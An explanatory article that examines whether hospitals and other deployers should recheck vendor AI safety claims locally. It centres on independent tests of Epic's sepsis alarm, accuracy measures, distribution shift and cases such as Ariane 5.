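# Should deployers revalidate vendor safety claims in their own setting before trusting an AI system?

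## What is a vendor safety claim, and what does it mean to check it locally?

A vendor safety claim is a statement by the organisation that builds or sells an AI system that a given version reaches a stated level of performance, or stays under a stated level of harm, for a stated use and under stated conditions. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, relies on the vendor's evidence in a different setting, often a hospital or city that the vendor has never studied. A local check is any test or review in the deployer's own setting, from a short installation test to a study of thousands of cases. Hospitals, robotaxi regulators and factory engineers all have to decide how much local checking a claim needs, and their practices differ a good deal.

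The first version of the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, computed a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a set value. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death among hospital patients. Epic's fact sheet reported an accuracy score of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on their own patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Accuracy is a safety concern for a hospital deciding whether to switch on such an alarm, because a missed case can be fatal and frequent false alarms wear out the staff who must respond to real ones.

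### The five parts of a claim

Nobody can test the words "good accuracy". A testable claim names a version, a use, a setting, a measure and a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of Epic's alarm at four US health systems, and their results for Michigan make a complete claim when written out in full:

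> One large academic hospital (setting) uses version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, tuned on the hospital's past records (version), to warn staff about possible sepsis in adult emergency patients and inpatients (use). When the alarm is set to sound at a score of 14 out of 100 (threshold), the model flags 60% of the visits in which sepsis develops, before it develops (measure).

If a safety claim omits the model's version, the hospital does not know which product passed. Epic released the first model in 2018 and replaced it in 2022 with a different type of algorithm. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations ran the second version while more than 100 still ran the first. Tuning is a further complication because all four health systems adjusted the model to their own historical records before switching it on. Wong and colleagues therefore could not tell how well it works untuned,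 and a hospital that skips tuning cannot rely on their figures.

A claim's description of use needs to state which cases are excluded. Epic advises that scores in the first hour are unreliable for a patient who has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the 60% in the claim above covers only the rest.

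The alarm's accuracy score varied by setting, from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients. It also depends on the measure. Michigan's 0.82 counts each hospital visit once, but the figure falls to 0.75 if each score the alarm produces every 15 minutes counts as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours. The definition of sepsis differed too. For its first version, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician stepped in. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. The two sides had therefore measured different things, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis".

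The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than the claimed 60% of cases. For systems without an adjustable cut-off, the threshold is the pass mark, such as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles for a robotaxi.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job for a particular use. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, says that validation requires the tester to know the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will own the system. A vendor can therefore complete verification in-house, but it cannot complete validation for a buyer whose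 circumstances it does not know. The buyer knows those circumstances but lacks the developer's insight into the model.

The Michigan dispute fits this division well. Epic had built a model to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis, and it may have met that specification. But a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics gains little from an alarm. The usage of both terms is not fully settled, and NIST was still asking the public how to define them in August 2026, with its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

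Medical statisticians also classify tests by where the test cases come from. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls a test internal when it uses the same patient population that the developers worked with, for instance a portion they held back. External validation uses new patients, from a later period or a different place, which need not be where the model will be deployed. A good result in Boston gives a hospital in Leeds some useful evidence, but it doesn't measure how the model performs on patients in Leeds. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) adds that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the patients the model is meant for.

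In local validation, the deployer measures the system's performance on its own cases, against known outcomes. Some bodies use the term more loosely. *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology*, guidance from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, includes everything from testing whether the software can process local data to running long pilot studies. The regulator calls this work essential, although British law does not require it.

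### How to read the accuracy figures

The table shows what Michigan's results mean for 1,000 patients, with each hospital visit counted as one patient and figures rounded to whole people.

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis develops | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| No sepsis | 163 | 796 | 959 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of cases without sepsis that do not set it off, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 25 of 188, or 13%. Nurses at this hospital would answer seven or eight alarms to find one patient with sepsis.

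Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is as well as on the alarm:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ [sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

If the incidence of sepsis halves while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 13% to about 7%. So a vendor can report this share accurately, and it can still be wrong from the first day at a hospital where sepsis is less common, even if the software has no fault.

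The fact sheet reports a different kind of score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how well a model's alarms will work on a ward. The model had a higher AUROC at MetroHealth than at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.92 against 0.85. Yet only 20% of its alarms at MetroHealth were correct, against 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

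AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk will turn out to have the condition. If a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates risk will send people for needless biopsies, even if it ranks patients well. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over about 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. A deployer who rechecked only the AUROC would have missed that, by the end of that period, the formula predicted that 7.6% of patients would die when 2.8% did.

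### What a deployer can do

The easiest option for a deployer is to accept the claim and switch the system on. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly do this with sepsis tools.

It can also check whether the vendor's evidence includes the five parts and whether the test patients resembled its own. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reasonably calls for accuracy figures to come with details of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. Vendors do not always provide this. HealthDay (2021) quoted the Michigan researchers' complaint about "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". Wong and colleagues got Epic's internal results for version 2 from a Microsoft Teams meeting with the company.

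A short installation check tests whether the system runs in the deployer's setting, including whether the software can read the local records and whether scores arrive in time for staff to act on them. It will expose a broken data feed, but it does not measure accuracy.

Local validation measures accuracy directly. The hospital runs the model on past patients whose outcomes it knows, fills in a table like the one above and picks a threshold. It can then run a silent trial, in which the system scores current patients but the people who would act on the scores cannot see them. Youssef and colleagues recommend this sequence, with further tuning on data from the silent trial. They think even a small amount of local data from a short period can help.

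Alternatively, the deployer can go live in stages, perhaps starting with one ward, and monitor the results. The four health systems in the sepsis study also measured performance in live use. They tuned version 2 on old records, replaced version 1 with it, and measured it while staff responded to its alerts. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. Unlike a silent trial, live measurement can bias the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders formed part of the study's definition of sepsis, they could make the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small.

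A deployer can combine these options, and the stakes are a sensible guide to how thoroughly it should check a claim. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a framework for hospitals that adopt prediction models for use around surgery, bases the amount of validation on the scope of the deployment and the clinical consequences, and rejects a universal minimum.

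Who makes the choice varies by field. In clinical AI, the deployer is the hospital or health system. In industrial automation, it is the company whose plant receives the machine, and testing is split between the vendor's premises and the plant. With robotaxis, the vendor is often also the deployer, because the company that builds the driving system runs the cars. In those cases, there is no separate buyer to question the safety claim before the cars go on public roads, so the local check falls to a public authority.

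### Why check, and why not

A fact sheet gives the buyer little idea how much differences between settings will matter. Van Calster and colleagues point out that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They conclude that even good results from tens of varied locations do not guarantee that a model will work well at the next one. Youssef and colleagues go further. If a model predicted hospital readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible, given how differently those places deliver care. A vendor also has an interest in the result, and can make its product look better without cheating, because it chooses the test hospitals, the definition of a case and the method of counting. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026)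 found that Epic had reported clearly higher accuracy than independent testers did for three of its tools, but not for its index of patient deterioration. Interviewees in Health Education England's *Local validation*, a study of how health workers come to trust AI, saw a risk in "blind" acceptance of tests done elsewhere.

The first drawback of local validation is its cost, and the same interviewees doubted that every site could keep funding and staffing it. A small test can also mislead. A hospital that tried the alarm on the 1,000 patients in the table would see 41 cases of sepsis, and with so few, chance alone could put the measured sensitivity anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The hospital could then reject a good alarm or accept a bad one. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, which at Michigan's rate means roughly 2,400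 to 4,900 patients. Delay also does harm if the system works. Version 2 of the sepsis model beat version 1 on every measure at all four health systems, so a hospital that holds it back for a year of testing may spend that year with the worse alarm. How much harm that does is unclear, since the study did not measure whether version 2 saves lives.

These objections are strongest against a full study at every site and much weaker against less demanding options. Checking a fact sheet for its five parts causes no delay. A hospital has to choose an alarm threshold anyway, and it cannot safely copy a neighbour's, because thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

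## Why can a claim that was true where it was tested be false somewhere else?

A performance figure depends on where and when a system was tested, as well as on the system itself. In a hospital, the patients, equipment and staff all affect the figure, so it can change while the software stays the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it meets in use. Let X stand for the inputs, such as a patient's age and blood results, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. A shift can change how common each kind of input is, written P(X), how common the outcome is, P(Y), or how likely the outcome is for a given input, P(Y|X). A claim can also fail when none of these has changed, for instance because staff ignore the system's alarms or never receive them.

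### A different mix of cases

A change in P(X) is called covariate shift. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models that predict cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUROC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on new patients. The new patients came from clinical trials, which often enrol similar people, and a model has more trouble ranking people who are alike. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so the narrower mix of patients explained about a third of the drop.

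The mix of cases can also make a system look better than it is. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out that many conditions have subtypes, some easier to predict than others. A hospital with many easy cases will get better results than the vendor did, and a vendor could fill a test set with easy cases on purpose.

A model that transfers from one setting to another may not transfer in the opposite direction. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models from academic hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but those from community hospitals did not carry over to academic ones. The researchers suspect this is partly because community hospitals admit nursing home residents more often.

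### A different base rate

Suppose an alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both a specialist hospital and a general hospital. The condition affects 20% of patients at the specialist hospital and 2% at the general one. The table covers 1,000 patients at each.

| | Specialist hospital | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 180 | 18 |
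| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 260 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |

The vendor's two figures are true at both hospitals, yet about five in six alarms at the general hospital are false. It has nearly the same number of false alarms as the specialist hospital but far fewer sick patients to detect. For 69% of its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the general hospital could have only 8 false alarms, which would require a specificity of 99.2%. Raising the alarm threshold would bring it closer to that, but the system would then miss more of the 20 sick patients. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring at the general hospital, where 99.8% of patients who set off no alarm are free of the condition, compared with 97.3% at the specialist hospital.

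Such gaps are common. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. An alarm with the figures above would be right 76% of the time at the oncology centres and 50% of the time elsewhere. That calculation is too simple, because it assumes sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings. All the models in the study ranked patients better at the oncology centres, so the mix of cases differed as well as the base rate.

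Test sets can differ even more from ordinary practice. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) used data from Emory University, where 27 of 103 cases were malignant, and from the iCAD dataset, where 447 of 449 were. A program that called every mass malignant would have a positive predictive value of 26% on the Emory data and over 99% on iCAD.

Lasko and colleagues consider a different base rate fairly easy to correct for, at least in simple models, but the deployer has to know that the base rate is what changed. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which confusing a different mix of cases with a different base rate could lead to a correction that made calibration worse.

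### A changed relation between inputs and outcome

Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths using data from patients who fell ill before vaccines existed. After vaccination became widespread, the model would have dangerously overestimated the risk of death. The ages and scans of a deployer's patients might still look the same as those in the vendor's data, so the deployer could miss the change unless it also checked which patients died.

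Textbook definitions of covariate shift assume that the mix of cases changes but the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping that assumption, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a hospital with older patients may also differ in how age relates to risk.

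Sometimes two sites label the same disease differently. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2020) calls this annotation shift and gives the example of one centre relying on senior radiologists to label images while another relies on trainees. The dispute over Epic's sepsis alarm was partly about such a difference in labelling.

### Different instruments, records and connections

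A new scanner can change an AI system's output even if it comes from the same manufacturer as the old one. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system recommended further tests for 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one. The University of Glasgow reports that, in a study of 55,000 cases in Scotland, both the scanning equipment and its software affected another system, Mia, which needed local tuning to perform as expected.

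A model may even use the instrument as a clue. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The score fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, little better than guessing, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from the circumstances in which the X-rays were taken, and another hospital may use its scanners differently.

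Differences in record-keeping cause failures that are harder to notice. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals may use the same coding system for laboratory tests but give equivalent tests different codes, or report results in different units. More careful measurement does not necessarily prevent failures, because a model fitted to rough data can do worse on precise data.

The system also has to fit into the local workflow. Kelly and colleagues interviewed nine British screening services, and eight of them ran their work on paper. The national screening software also could not automatically record the AI's results. An accuracy test on stored images would not reveal either problem.

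### Different human responses

A system's performance depends partly on who uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what care to seek. When given the full scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group who used whatever they liked, mostly internet searches.

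Users often didn't mention important symptoms to the models, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then left many of those correct suggestions out of their answers. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and they may be better at asking for missing details. But in the study, the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them, so a high exam score is weak evidence that a newer model no longer has these problems.

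### A different version or setting, and change over time

A claim covers one version of a system with particular settings, and even the right settings can go out of date. Kelly and colleagues chose thresholds for two London services using data mostly from 2016, then ran the system silently on new patients from late 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, so it could still rank the images, but the threshold no longer suited the new patients. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They attribute the shift to newer machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of cases.

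Drift can happen without any new equipment. Van Calster and colleagues cite models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, built on data from patients in 2003. By 2012 the injury rate had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROC stayed near 0.75. A successful model can also appear to overestimate risk because its warnings may lead doctors to prevent some of the injuries it predicted.

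Only some changes do harm. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that a drop in how often one hospital ordered two common blood tests shifted the data and made predictions worse for some groups of patients. They detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

### Why no model is validated once and for all

A study at one hospital in one year shows how a prediction model performed at that hospital in that year. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can ever call such a model "validated" without qualification, because patients and measurements vary and both change over time.

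Clinicians can differ in how they record even basic facts about a patient. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. A later survey found that some clinicians asked about it more thoroughly than others, and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

Together, such differences can make a model's performance vary widely, as they did for one that predicts deaths from COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and found an average AUROC of 0.77. They estimated that in a new group the AUROC would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between 23% and 189% of the number predicted. A hospital that knew only the average would know little about how well the model would work for its own patients.

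A local validation is also a snapshot. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before use, with monitoring afterwards. Their argument rules out permanent certification, but it does not show that most claims fail to transfer. Google's mammography system, for example, kept its accuracy across five screening services with different equipment and working practices. How much performance varies has to be measured for each system.

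### Ariane 5

Conventional software can fail in the same way. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

The rocket tracked its own movement with two identical units, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would use the same software.

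Ariane 5 also followed a different flight path, on which horizontal speed built up five times faster. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits of memory set aside for it. The software treated this as a fault and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The backup unit had just failed for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

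Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. To save computing capacity, they left the other three unprotected, believing that these either could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin. This was true of the variable that depended on horizontal speed on Ariane 4's flight path.

Nobody tested the units on Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the specification. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable was feasible, and the board concluded that it would have exposed the fault. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers regarded the units as already fully qualified. They also thought that the test signals would be too imprecise, that real equipment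 could not simulate failures, and that the units and the simulator ran at different speeds. The board accepted these points as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for the new rocket. After the accident, a simulation with the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

The main cause here was an extreme change in the mix of cases, because the new flight produced values that no Ariane 4 flight could reach. A bad connection between systems made it worse, since the main computer could not distinguish diagnostic data from flight data. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the conditions under which a claim is meant to hold. If the supplier had written down the envelope, someone could have compared it with the new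 flight path on paper.

### Claims that were wrong from the start

When a system does badly in a local check, the vendor's claim may have been true at the original site but failed to transfer, or it may never have been true. Lasko and colleagues list several ways to get an inflated result at the original site. A model can overfit, meaning it relies on chance patterns in its training data. Information that would not be available in real use can also leak into the test. The developers of CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays, at first divided their data by image, so pictures of the same patient could appear in both training and testing. After they corrected this leak, the model still did worse at other hospitals, so its performance had been inflated at first and also failed to transfer.

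The claim may also be true but answer a different question. In 1997, researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with normal hospital care, hoping to learn who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction was right for patients in hospital, but using it to send someone with asthma home would have been dangerous.

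A case that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought against the company Workado shows how hard these failures can be to separate. Workado advertised a tool as "98 percent" accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. According to the FTC's complaint, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, to detect machine-written academic text. If the tool does reach 98% on academic papers, that accuracy didn't carry over to blog posts. But Workado also told customers that the tool was developed using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which the FTC disputes. A customer who tested the tool on blog posts would have seen roughly 53% either way.

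To tell a faulty vendor test from a real difference between sites, someone has to repeat the test with the same version, the same definitions and the same kind of cases. If the system fails again, the claim was probably wrong. This usually takes data that only the vendor holds, though a hospital can do part of the work by scoring its own patients with the vendor's definition of the disease. If that closes the gap between its results and the vendor's, the definition explains the gap. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures whether faulty development or real differences between sites cause more failures, although they expect real differences to account for many. A new threshold may be enough if the hospital's patients differ from the vendor's, but if the vendor's test was faulty, the hospital has reason to doubt the rest of the fact sheet too.

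## Do clinical AI claims hold up in other hospitals?

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's sepsis alarm as perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. Independent teams have tested both versions of the alarm. At most hospitals with published results, version 1 was less accurate than Epic claimed. Version 2's accuracy has been much closer to Epic's figures, but it still varies between hospitals, and most of the alarms are false.

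### The first version of the sepsis alarm

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The Michigan test covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. It gave an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83.

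Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. With the threshold at a score of 6, the alarm sounded in 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of alarms were correct. Staff had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught, so the alarm sounded in about 38 stays for each patient it might have helped staff treat sooner.

Epic objected to the threshold and, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, recommended a higher one for attending physicians and nurses to reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

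Epic's better defence is that people disagree about how to define sepsis. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnostic codes, much as Epic had, and measured an AUROC of 0.83, according to Dutta and colleagues. That is at the top of Epic's range, so the fact sheet may have been accurate under Epic's own definition.

Results vary among hospitals in the same study, which a different definition cannot explain. Researchers tested version 1 of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients,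 and that the model may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less sick.

Patel and colleagues obtained the nine individual results, which ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The model scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. The pattern is loose, though, since the model scored 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% and 0.60 at one with 6.5%. A health system that tests a model at its main hospital therefore can't assume the same result at its other sites, even with the same software and owner.

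### Epic's other prediction tools

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares their pooled AUROCs with Epic's own figures. Some studies contributed several results, one for each hospital or patient group.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Pooled independent figure | Lowest and highest result | Number of results |
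|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 15 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 7 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |

Two more tools had one independent study each. The one that predicts death in intensive care scored 0.89, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported. The one that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed scored 0.84, but Epic had published no figure for comparison.

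The 11 results in the pooled sepsis figure come from only two organisations, nine from the hospital network described above and two from the University of Michigan. The gap for the end-of-life tool may partly reflect which patients were studied. Two of its three studies gave 0.71 and 0.73, but they included only cancer patients, who are more alike and so harder to rank. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and gave 0.82, which is much closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

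The deterioration index shows how a claim can be right on average but wrong for a particular hospital. Its pooled score nearly matches Epic's, but the score ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For all five pooled tools, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance. With samples this large, that percentage can be high even when the differences are small. The lowest and highest results are a better guide to what a hospital might get.

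Thresholds did not transfer well either. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life tool identified 63% of the patients who died in a study of people with metastatic cancer, but only 23% in the study of older people in general.

Selective publication could distort all these figures. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, and that they themselves may have removed more poor results by excluding papers without an AUROC. The true averages would then be even lower. The bias could also run the other way, because a bad result for a famous product makes a more interesting paper. University hospitals ran many of the tests, and their patients tend to be sicker, so the sepsis alarm might do better at a small community hospital than the published results suggest.

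Epic replied that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models. Its spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site, and pointed to the independent study at four health systems. This is a fair point about sepsis, where all the pooled results concern version 1, but it was less reassuring for the many organisations still running that version. The spokesperson also said that the call for local validation matches Epic's own guidance to customers.

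### The second version

Three studies published in 2026 tested version 2. Wong and colleagues measured it in live use at four health systems, after it had been tuned to each site. Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, then ran a silent trial there. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran it silently, without tuning, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

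| Health system | Visits | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts (untuned) | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The last column uses a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases (62% at Tufts). All six rows use Sepsis-3, a definition based on signs of infection and organ failure, though the Tufts team measured organ failure with a simpler score. The first four rows leave out some first-hour cases, as Epic advises.

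Epic had told Wong and colleagues to expect an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's own tests also found that 14% to 20% of alarms were correct at 60% sensitivity. Michigan falls just short of both ranges and the other five match or exceed them, so by this standard Epic's claims for version 2 were accurate.

Version 2 is also a clear improvement. At Michigan, version 1 alerted in 18% of hospital stays and caught a third of the sepsis cases. Version 2 would alert in about 19% of visits and catch 60% of the cases the study counted. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients. But Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and version 1's AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems.

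All four health systems in that study had tuned the model, but their AUROCs still differed by up to 0.10. The spread was narrower than version 1's 0.19, but tuning may not be the reason, because version 2 also uses a different type of algorithm and a different definition of sepsis. The untuned model at Tufts scored in the middle of the range. Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have improved it, but none of the three studies compared tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

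Tuning can adjust how much weight a model gives to each piece of information, but it doesn't make difficult cases easier to detect. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than infections that begin in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with more complex patients, and they had the lower AUROCs.

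The same pattern appears inside a single health system. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues explain that nearly everyone in intensive care is at high risk, so the model has less to distinguish between patients. The AUROC for whole visits was similar at academic hospitals (0.88), community hospitals (0.90) and small rural hospitals (0.89). For this model, the type of unit may therefore matter more than the type of hospital.

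False alarms remain the main weakness. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged more than a fifth of all visits, and only 11% of those flags were correct. At least half the alarms were false at every threshold. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

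### How the method changes the result

Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which is common in research, one from the federal programme that measures hospital quality, and one that public health officials use to track sepsis nationally.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
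| Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Public health tracking | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The AUROC changed by 0.09 between definitions of sepsis, although the patients, hospitals and software were the same. That is almost as large as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems in the other study. The quality-reporting definition gives the best AUROC, but it counts the fewest cases as sepsis, so fewer alarms are correct under it than under Sepsis-3.

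The counting method matters even more. Most studies reduce each visit's many scores to one, which gave an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts. When the researchers instead used the recent scores at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. The share of correct alarms fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

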